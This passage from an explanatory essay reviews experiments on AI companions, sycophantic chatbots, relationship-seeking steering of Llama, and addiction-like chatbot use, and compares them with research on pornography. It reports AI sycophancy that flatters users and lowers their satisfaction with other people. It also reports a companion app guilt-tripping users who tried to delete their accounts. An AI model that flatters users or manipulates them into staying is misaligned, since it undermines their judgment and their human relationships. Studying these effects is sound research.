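Pornography resembles AI companions more closely than magazine pictures do, because people use it repeatedly to meet a need that a partner could also meet. *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (Wright, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2017) pooled 50 studies with more than 50,000 participants from 10 countries. People who used more pornography were less satisfied with their relationships and sex lives, but no less satisfied with their bodies or themselves. In separate analyses of men and women, the link to lower satisfaction was significant only for men.

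Miller and colleagues report that, among men, pornography use had a correlation of −0.12 with relationship satisfaction and −0.14 with sexual satisfaction. Among women, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of −0.12 is small. If we picked two men at random, and both measures followed the usual bell curves, the heavier user would be less satisfied with his relationship about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

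Even that small link may not mean that pornography causes dissatisfaction, since unhappy men may turn to pornography. Studies that follow people over time help a little in telling which comes first. Among newlyweds, husbands' pornography use and their relationship satisfaction each predicted the other, and in a large sample of married Americans, men's use predicted worse marriages six years later.

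*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* (2023) compared people with themselves over three waves of a survey. When men's use rose, their partners' reports of sexual satisfaction fell (β = −0.23), while women's use made no clear difference. Comparing a man with himself rules out explanations such as a strict upbringing, which doesn't change from year to year. But a couple who began quarrelling between two waves might show the same pattern, because the quarrels could cause both the viewing and the dissatisfaction.

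*Men who consume pornography report lower sexual satisfaction than female viewers* (Petrova, 2026) is a much larger analysis, covering 21 studies with 138,192 participants. It adds little evidence about causation because it compares men with women rather than heavy users with light ones, and all the studies measured participants at a single point in time.

Miller and colleagues tested whether men come to want the kind of sex they see in pornography and are then disappointed when their partners don't provide it, as many researchers suspect. In two samples of more than 300 heterosexual men each, those who watched more pornography did have a stronger preference for such sex, but this preference did not explain their dissatisfaction. If anything, it may have improved their sex lives by adding variety.

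The data better fit the explanation that men who watched more pornography masturbated more often and may have had less desire left for their partners. Both samples were cross-sectional, so they can't establish this either. Still, a man's preferences can change without making him less happy with his partner, and any drop in his happiness can have causes unrelated to his standards.

### From images to companions

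The replications give some reason to think that AI companions won't quickly spoil established relationships. A man rating a stranger's photograph has only her looks to go on, but he knows his partner from years together, and seeing 16 pictures does little to change his view of her. If patience works like looks, companions will affect judgments of new acquaintances more than judgments of old friends. That could still do harm, because people might dismiss acquaintances who would have become friends.

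We can infer little from the research on images about how strong a companion's effect would be. A centrefold is the same for everyone and doesn't react, whereas a companion can learn that one user hates interruptions and another wants to hear that she was right, so it can outdo people on the quality each user cares about. People may also talk to a companion for hours a week over months, while most of the image experiments lasted less than an hour.

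The contrast could also favour people. A user who has spent an evening with a chatbot that has no body and no past may find a friend's company richer than before. If people judge chatbots and humans by separate standards, there may be no contrast in either direction. How human the companion seems might matter a good deal, because a chatbot with a name, a voice and a life story is harder to treat as a separate category.

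Idealized images and affirming chatbots probably also differ in how they affect people's views of themselves. Idealized images tend to make people think worse of themselves, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that an affirming chatbot made people more convinced that they had been right. A user whose opinion of himself rises may become harder to please, even if his standards for other people haven't changed.

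The lip example applies to AI companions if people always want a little more patience than they are used to. A companion that supplied it would gradually make that level of patience seem normal, and users would then want slightly more. A company training on ratings could keep meeting that demand, which no friend could do for long. Nobody has shown that people respond to patience this way, and they may well reach a point where they have enough of it.

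The largest difference is that companions compete with real people for the same conversations. A chatbot can use up what a man would have told his wife, which a poster on his wall can't. Someone who has already gone over her bad day with a companion may have little left to say at dinner, even though she would rather have told her husband. He gets a duller evening, she enjoys it less, and on a questionnaire she looks like someone whose standards have risen. Miller and colleagues' results are a reason to check for this before blaming a change in taste. One test is for her to keep the app closed until after dinner for a day or two. The conversation should recover at once if she had only talked herself out, but not if she now finds her husband a poor listener.

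## Experiments on AI use and the choice of human support

In early 2026, researchers asked 592 Americans to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and to name the friend, relative or partner they would normally ask. Each participant then discussed the situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, chosen at random. Compared with those who got the neutral AI, those who got the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.27). They also expected that it would take more effort to get the person they had named to understand them (*d* = 0.18).

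The second effect is small. If we picked one participant from each group at random, the one with the sycophantic AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time. Participants only predicted how the conversation would go, and a friend may understand them well.

This was one of five experiments, with 3,075 participants in total, on sycophantic AI and people's closest relationships. In another, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about their situation, either with an AI or with someone close to them. They wanted much more understanding and care from a person (*d* = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64), but about as much practical advice from either. When 391 other people discussed a situation with an AI, they rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on understanding and care (0.54) and on recognition (0.73), with no clear difference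 in practical advice. Sycophancy therefore improved the AI's ratings on the two qualities that people wanted more from a person. Participants did not rate a friend in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether the AI matched one.

Both versions ran on GPT-4o. The researchers made the neutral version by having a second model strip validating language from its replies, so this version was probably more reserved than the chatbots most people use.

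A further 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI without knowing which was which, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's style would therefore reward affirmation much as training on their ratings does, although nearly half of these participants preferred a less flattering version.

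### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

The largest of the five experiments lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, who matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group was assigned none. The participants chose from topics where they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could harm them.

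Each week, participants in the AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. Ratings for friends and family stayed higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.33).

There are two reasons to doubt that this apparent preference drift is real. The difference appeared early and persisted, whereas drift should build up with exposure. And the weekly question was about the particular chatbot each participant had been using. Suppose we sent one group to a good restaurant and another to a mediocre one, then asked how much they would like to eat there instead of at home. The first group would be keener, even if nobody's taste in food had changed. The survey before the trial was about AI chatbots in general, so it can't show how each person's answer to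 the weekly question changed.

People liked the sycophantic AI mostly because they felt understood. In a statistical analysis, this feeling accounted for 59% of the difference in where they would seek advice. Finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48% and feeling good afterwards for 34%. The three overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty about what to do did not explain the difference. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

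### Lower satisfaction with other people

Participants with the sycophantic AI spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but they were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 points out of 7 against 5.70, *d* = 0.26). They seem to have judged other people's company more harshly, as one would expect from a contrast effect.

The researchers looked for an explanation in how understood participants felt. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, that gap was only 0.13 points, which is 0.43 points narrower. Participants with narrower gaps also tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. The published figures imply that each point of narrowing went with about 0.18 points less satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives

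0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08

or about 41% of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction. Statisticians call this a mediation analysis, because it estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference on its own. The researchers concluded that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to the humans in people's lives.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the gap also depends on how understood participants feel by other people. Suppose a participant's sister is short with her all week. She feels less understood by people, which narrows the gap, and she enjoys their company less, but the AI caused neither change. Weeks like this would link narrow gaps to low satisfaction even if nobody ever compared a chatbot with a person. Since the sycophantic AI also narrowed the gap, by being warm, the calculation would wrongly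 attribute to it some of the dissatisfaction caused by other people's curtness. That would also explain why feeling understood by the AI did not explain satisfaction by itself. The experiment randomly assigned the chatbots but not the gap, so it provides better evidence that satisfaction was lower than of why it was lower.

Another possible explanation is that the AI took participants' side in quarrels and left them thinking worse of the other people involved. The researchers tested this on 1,099 more people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people surer they were right, but they compared an affirming AI with one that criticized. The effect might also appear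 over twelve conversations even though it did not appear after one.

Flattery also does not seem to have raised people's opinion of themselves much. When comparing themselves with the average person, participants in the sycophantic group did not rate themselves significantly higher than those in the neutral group did. They rated themselves slightly higher relative to specific people in their lives, but the difference could be due to chance.

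### Comparisons with people who did not use AI

Comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one helps isolate the effect of sycophancy, but not the effect of using AI at all. Satisfaction scores were 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, which could mean that the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. A comparison with the fourth group, which was not assigned any AI conversations, could have shown which. But that group filled in surveys only at the start and end, while the questions about satisfaction and advice were asked weekly. The researchers do compare this group with the others on general well-being, which AI use may have improved slightly.

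*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on a broad measure of social health, which included how people felt about the things they did with others. It also had no significant effect on how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

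That is somewhat reassuring, but only 155 people finished. In a trial of that size, an effect as large as the drop in satisfaction above would reach statistical significance only a little more than a third of the time. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire for someone to talk to, support or company after one and two weeks, but not after three. Talking to Replika may have made them want more company or reminded them that they lacked it. The questions did not specify human company, so some participants may have wanted more time with Replika.

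In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. The 14-day group became more satisfied with their social interactions than the one-day group, but the difference of 0.14 standard deviations narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The 14-day group also saw more people in person, which could have improved their social lives without changing how they judged a given conversation. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the result provides little evidence about companionship.

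During the ban, some participants turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. They had nothing else to ask, so their behavior after the ban is better evidence of their preferences. Two weeks after it ended, the 14-day group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group. But the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference, so participants may have overestimated how much they had changed their habits. Only 442 of the original 625 answered the follow-up survey.

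### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether a single conversation changes whom people want to confide in next. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. Across three studies, 63–76% chose the AI. In two of the studies, participants then had a five-minute text conversation with an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

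Most participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments had preferred a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a stranger's judgment in a conversation than when they only receive one reply. Their participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also much more judgmental, and these two beliefs best predicted whom they chose.

People who had asked for an AI and got one felt more empathy from it and enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a human did. People who had asked for a human but got an AI mostly rated it no higher than others rated their human partners. An automated grader rated the AI equally empathetic with both groups, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies. If so, an AI's advantage in supportive conversation may depend on people already wanting to talk to one.

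After the conversation, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Because of what the same people had chosen beforehand, this difference is weaker evidence that talking to an AI draws people towards AI than it appears on its own.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
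|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI raised the share of people who chose AI by about 2 percentage points, and talking to a human stranger lowered it by about 17. Most of the difference between the two groups came from people who had talked to a stranger becoming more willing to do so again.

The exact split is uncertain because the first question offered "another participant" and the second offered a human stranger at some future time. This change may have moved everyone's answers in one direction. The assignment was also not perfectly random. For example, people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead. But these problems are unlikely to account for the whole difference between the groups.

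The strangers had this effect although they weren't especially good at giving support. They typed about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. People who had asked for a human and got one received less emotional support than they had expected. But participants found their human partners much less judgmental than they had feared, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. The AI also surprised people, mainly by being more supportive than they expected (by 1.07 points).

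### How far one choice leads to the next

Path dependence means that earlier choices or experiences, including accidental ones, influence later choices. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come to confide in AI by accident. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague and gets a sympathetic reply. The next time she is upset, she thinks of the chatbot sooner. People become friends at work in much the same way.

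They expect the pull towards AI to be stronger than the pull towards a person, because a colleague is sometimes busy or distracted, while an AI answers at once and is reliably kind. Going back to people therefore means giving up something dependable, which gets harder the longer someone has relied on it.

That is plausible, but the five-minute conversations don't show it, since contact with a human moved people's choices at least as much as contact with an AI. We can use the results to work out how much path dependence they imply. Suppose people always get the partner they choose, and only the latest conversation affects the next choice. If a share *p* of them talk to an AI this time, the share choosing an AI next time is

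0.701*p* + 0.455(1 − *p*)

Suppose everyone in one group starts by talking to an AI, and everyone in another starts by talking to a stranger. After one conversation, 70% of the first group and 46% of the second choose AI. After three conversations, the figures are 61% and 59%, and both groups settle at about 60%, so which one people happened to talk to first would hardly matter after a few rounds.

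Availability could matter more. If half the people who want a human can't find one and use an AI instead, the share choosing AI settles at about 66%. Those people miss the pleasant surprise of talking to a stranger. The effect is modest in this example, but it supports the concern that AI use grows partly because AI is available when people aren't.

The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. A person's twentieth good conversation with a chatbot may add to the effect of the first nineteen, and some people won't change their minds whatever happens. Most people have friends to talk to and may already know how those friends respond. If so, another conversation with a friend would teach them less than the conversations with strangers did.

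### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One group discussed personal topics, such as what they were grateful for. A second discussed impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and a third talked about whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one option, so the figures for AI and humans add up to more than 100%.

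| Topic of conversation | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Even in the group that talked about personal topics, far more people chose a human than an AI at the end. But the changes are large for about five minutes of use a day, and these participants were choosing between AI and people in general, who could include their friends.

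The trial had no group without AI, so holidays or the season could explain changes over time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point this out in the original report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which deals mainly with loneliness and dependence. This is a much smaller problem for comparisons between topics than for the overall figures, because a holiday would affect people discussing their feelings (the personal group) and people discussing technology (the impersonal group) alike. Only the personal group's choices changed much. Compared with the impersonal group, its choice of AI rose by about 13 points and its choice of humans fell by about 9.

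The starting figures are a bigger worry. Before the trial, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group, and random assignment rarely leaves groups of several hundred people so far apart. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled met all the conditions for the analysis. If people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives were more likely to drop out of the personal group, those who remained would have been keener on AI from the start and perhaps easier to persuade. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial choices, which corrects for the difference in starting preference but not for any difference in how easily people were persuaded.

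People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. Each additional standard deviation of validation was associated with about twice the odds. People who were already warming to the chatbot probably confided in it more, which gave it more to validate, so this association doesn't show that validation caused the change. Validation also doesn't easily explain the results in the open-ended group. An automated classifier counted 10% of that group's conversations as emotional support, against 43% in the personal group, yet the open-ended group's choice of AI rose nearly as much.

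All of these are answers to survey questions. Nobody checked whom participants turned to the next time something went wrong.

### Learning, contrast and changed values

These results best fit a change in belief about the AI, one of the six changes that could lead someone to replace a friend with an app. After the five-minute conversations, people who had first wanted a human thought an AI was about as supportive as people who had wanted an AI thought it was beforehand. The month-long trial showed the same pattern. People who discussed technology with the chatbot learned little about what it is like as a confidant, and their choices hardly changed.

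Learning about AI does not so easily explain why fewer people in the personal group chose a human. Participants could pick several options, so they could have added the chatbot to their list and kept their friends on it. Some may have ignored this and named only their favourite. If they did not, about one in ten became less interested in talking to people about personal issues, which is the best evidence in either set of experiments for a change in what people want from one another.

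The lower satisfaction in the three-week trial and the expectation that a friend will take more effort both fit a contrast effect better than learning. But if the sycophantic AI had raised people's standard for being understood, they should also have felt less understood by other people. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell only slightly compared with the neutral group's, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A contrast effect should also fade after time away from the chatbot, but the trial couldn't test this because it didn't measure people again after a break.

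Habit and ease of access can't explain the results of the five-minute conversations, because both partners were equally easy to reach and nobody had time to form a habit. Over a month, habit or ease of access could affect what people do without affecting what they say they prefer.

The participants' values showed little sign of change. Those who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people as those who used the neutral one, and they would probably have spent less if they had come to care less about other people's company.

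## Wanting an AI companion more while liking it less

Someone who keeps going back to an AI companion may not enjoy it. Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, and liking is the pleasure taken in it. The two usually go together, but research on addiction shows that a person can come to want something more without liking it any better, and may even like it less.

### How wanting and liking come apart

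In the 1980s, most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains, and the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward. But when sugar solution was put in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without showing any more pleasure in it.

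Robinson and Berridge propose that, in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes this system overreact to reminders of the drug. The craving grows and can last for years, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time but their liking for it remained high and stable, so the gap between wanting and liking can widen even if liking doesn't fall.

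The theory concerns drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now think some people's gambling, binge eating or pornography use works in a similar way. Some of the best evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of them develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling or shopping.

If wanting can grow without liking, users may return to an app more often but get no more out of each visit. Their choice to return is then poor evidence that the app does them good.

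Fading enjoyment doesn't prove that anything is wrong, though. People visit a sick uncle without enjoying it and would be sorry to have stayed at home. In a good marriage, the early excitement fades and the attachment deepens. Before we call it harmful to want a companion more while liking it less, we need to know whether the person benefits in some other way.

### Adjusting how friendly an AI is

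Kirk and colleagues, whose survey of past AI use appeared at the start, looked for this separation between wanting and liking in the same trial. They used a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity, to vary relationship-seeking behaviour by small and reliable amounts. Such behaviour includes simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in stages before it chooses each word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one of these stages:

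adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the original activity is three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the steering vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). At λ = 1 the activity becomes (2.4, −0.8, −0.1), and at λ = −0.5 it becomes (1.8, −1.1, 0.8). Real models use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on contrasting examples of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding behaviour, then applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Positive values of λ made the model warmer and more personal, and negative values made it more formal. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but its strength is hard to control, and participants could have overridden it by asking for a different tone. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily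 more relationship-seeking as λ rose from −1 to 1, with little loss of coherence.

### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a strength of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They talked to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the rest debated UK policy. Half had a model that remembered their earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most results. About 90% finished the trial.

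A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation on their assigned topic and answered further questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues recruited them from the same pool, but did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty.

The main comparisons combine the two positive strengths and set them against the two negative ones. Most measures used scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average advantage of relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
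|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 points | Advantage narrowed |
| Helpful | 0.2 points, no clear difference | Little change |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness at parting | 6.0 points | Rose in both groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Asked only before and after |

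Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate friendliness strength of 0.5. People found the strongest setting less appealing, much as gull chicks pecked less at the thickest rod than at a thinner one. Peak shift would also produce a curve that rises and then falls, but the trial can't show whether it is the cause here. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

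The friendly models did not make people healthier or less lonely than the reserved ones. The difference in emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes a benefit larger than about 0.06. Conversations briefly lifted people's mood, but the lift shrank over the month. Participants who discussed personal topics ended with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than those who argued about policy.

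All of these comparisons are with models that Kirk and colleagues deliberately made cold. The wish for AI companionship may be 5.8 points higher because the friendly models attracted people, because the cold ones made people think AI is poor company, or both. The health results have the same limit. Everyone in the month-long trial used AI, so it can't show whether talking to the friendly model was better than not talking to a chatbot at all.

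Among people who had only one conversation, the model's friendliness made no significant difference to their wish for AI companionship a month later. Changing that wish apparently took repeated use, not just a good first impression.

Repeated use also changed beliefs. Participants on average still saw their AI as more like a tool than a friend, but those with a relationship-seeking model placed it 14.5 points closer to the "friend" end of the scale than those with a reserved model. Their belief that AI systems are actually conscious was also 4.9 points stronger. These beliefs might explain part of the greater wish for AI companionship, since someone who thinks a chatbot may have feelings has a new reason to spend time with it. That part of the increase would reflect a change in beliefs, not necessarily in preferences.

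### Whether people really liked the AI less

The relationship-seeking models' advantage fell from 11 points to 4, slightly more because people got used to the reserved models than because they tired of the others. Engagingness ratings of the reserved models rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month, while those of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points.

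The decline in feeling understood is also hard to generalize. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, participants felt increasingly understood. They were discussing decisions in their own lives with a different model that took their side, whereas half the participants in the trial that found the decline were debating policy. People may tire less quickly of an AI that agrees with them than of one that tells them about its own feelings.

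### Whether sadness at parting measures wanting

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking participants every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This is an odd measure of a drive to seek something, because a person can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting another one soon.

Robinson and Berridge separate wanting from the distress of going without. Many people with addictions relapse long after withdrawal has passed, when they aren't distressed. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button that delivered a dose too low for them to feel, while insisting they had no preference for it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* similarly distinguishes an ordinary desire, which has a goal the person can state, from the urges that cues trigger. A survey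 of people's desires may well miss these urges.

The rise in sadness may also simply reflect participants being sorry that the study was ending. Kirk and colleagues report that sadness rose by 1.92 points per week on average, but that the final week drove the increase. On the first three Fridays, participants had more conversations to come on Monday, but on the fourth the conversations were over. If the average rating had stayed at 40 for three weeks and then jumped to 46.4, a straight line fitted to those four numbers would rise by exactly 1.92 points per week, even though sadness had not increased before the final week.

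That explanation doesn't account for the 6-point difference between the friendly and reserved models, so the difference is still good evidence that people grow more attached to an AI that acts like a friend. But the explanation does weaken the claim that the attachment kept growing while the pleasure faded. Sadness rose only slightly faster with the friendlier models, and the difference barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045).

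At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did, compared with 28% of those who had a single conversation. This measures behavior rather than self-reports, but politeness or curiosity could also explain it. Goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest model, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

The emotional conversations may be better evidence that wanting and liking diverged. Compared with people who discussed policy, those who discussed personal topics found the AI less helpful on average, and their ratings of its helpfulness fell over the month. Yet they relied on it more, and the gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points to 10.1. One of the two questions about reliance asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which is much closer to wanting than sadness is. The other asked whether they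 had used its information or advice. Someone debating tax policy has less advice to use, which could explain a constant gap but not so easily a growing one.

A more direct test would be to leave the chatbot available after the payments stopped and record who came back, how often, and how much they enjoyed it.

### The number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own wanting and liking rose or fell over the month.

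| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% who wanted the AI more and liked it less as showing signals of dependency. By itself, that figure means very little, because everyone falls into one of the four groups, and if people's ratings changed at random, about a quarter would land in each.

We can make a better estimate of chance from the totals. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the share showing both would be

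0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28%

The actual share was lower. Across the whole trial, then, wanting and liking tended to move together, as they usually do.

The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative, because random wobbles should affect them all alike. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to suffer the outcome:

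number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The number was 23 for relationship-seeking models compared with reserved ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, as if the share had risen from 21% to a little over 25%. It was 11, or about 9 points, for a relationship-seeking model discussing emotional topics compared with a reserved model discussing political ones.

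Both estimates are rough. The first comparison had about 800 people on each side, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to several hundred. The second had only about 400 people on each side but showed a larger difference, with a plausible range of 7 to about 30. That is reasonably good evidence of some effect.

This result may not be an effect on wanting, though, because the novelty of a friendly chatbot wearing off could produce almost all of it. Among all participants whose liking fell, 56% wanted the AI more. Suppose this share was the same in both groups, but liking fell for 45% of people with a friendly model and 37% of those with a reserved one. The supposed dependency pattern would then appear in 25.2% of the friendly-model group and 20.7% of the reserved-model group, which gives a number needed to harm of 22.

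"Harm" is also a strong word for the outcome. The number includes anyone for whom one rating rose and another fell, whether or not they lost sleep, neglected their friends or tried to stop and couldn't.

### Training on first impressions

In approval training, people typically rate an AI after a short exchange, when relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing. In the trial, the advantage of this behaviour in engagingness was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. A reward model trained on first-session ratings would therefore greatly overestimate how engaging people would find the behaviour a month later.

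If both trends had continued in a straight line, the reserved models would have caught up in the seventh week. Nobody tested that, and habituation often levels off. The friendly models were still ahead at the end of the fourth week, so collecting ratings later would have weakened the pressure towards friendliness without removing it. Real users might also delete a reserved chatbot before they warm to it, since they aren't paid to keep talking to it as the participants were.

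Ratings of helpfulness neither favoured the friendly models nor changed much over the month, so a developer who trained on them would have had no reason to make the model act like a friend. Training on people's responses over a longer period only helps if the developer measures the right thing. Training on return visits, for example, could be worse than training on first impressions, because it rewards the model when people want to come back, whether or not they still enjoy the conversations.

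Commercial models have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year. The typical 2025 model behaved like the trial's model at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.28, a little over halfway from the unadjusted model to the strength people liked best.

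We would expect that if companies were selecting for what users like at first, but companies also design their models' personalities deliberately, and we can't tell the two causes apart from the trend alone. If ratings are the main cause, the rise should slow as models approach the level of friendliness that raters like most, because raters would mark down anything friendlier. If the rise continued well past that level, something other than ratings would have to be driving it.

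### Addiction-like use by companion role

The participants were ordinary adults, and five to ten minutes a day is light use. People who feel addicted to chatbots are more likely to be found on internet forums than in a study like this. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 334 Reddit posts and comments about chatbot addiction. It identifies three types: escaping into role-play, treating a chatbot as a friend or partner, and endlessly pursuing questions. In all three, users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, as if they had a genie.

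The types may need different remedies. Finding a substitute activity, for example, seemed to help more with role-play. An app can make leaving even harder. Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Critics point out that there is little evidence of people suffering serious consequences or becoming unable to function. By comparison, the World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder requires that people lose control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continue despite harm, typically for a year. A four-week trial is too short to show such a pattern. The posts that Shen and colleagues collected do describe conflict with the rest of life and failed attempts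 to quit, but the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the sample can't show how common these problems are.

The signs of addiction that people show seem to depend on the role their companion plays. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. The model also assigned each companion a role and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. Companions that acted as romantic partners or soulmates were the most likely to dominate people's thoughts and routines (29% and 32% of interactions). But disruption to work, relationships or personal goals was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%).

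These figures rely on a broad definition of addiction. One user wrote that she had sent her companion a picture of a burrito and was blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues count that as two signs of addiction, though a new human boyfriend could easily have the same effect. The most common sign in every role was using the AI to change one's mood, which people also do with music and tea.

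The result for coaches could also have an innocent explanation. People often look for a coach because their work or relationships are already going badly, and they are likely to mention those troubles when they write about the coaching. To learn whether coaching made things worse, researchers would have to follow people from before they started.

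## Whether AI companionship replaces human relationships

Of the people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for 28 days, about one in ten stopped choosing humans as confidants. This was a survey answer, and people who gave it may still see family and friends regularly. To know whether AI companions replace people, researchers have to track how users spend their time and what happens to their friendships.

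The displacement hypothesis is that time or intimacy with an AI replaces time or intimacy with people. The rival hypothesis is that AI supplements human contact by filling hours that would otherwise be empty or by giving shy people practice at socializing.

| | If AI replaces people | If AI supplements people |
|---|---|---|
| Time with others | Falls as AI use rises | Stays the same, or rises if practice builds confidence |
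| Number of friends | Falls slowly, as old friendships lapse and fewer new ones form | Stays the same or rises |
| Loneliness | Rises, unless the AI makes up for the lost company | Stays the same or falls |

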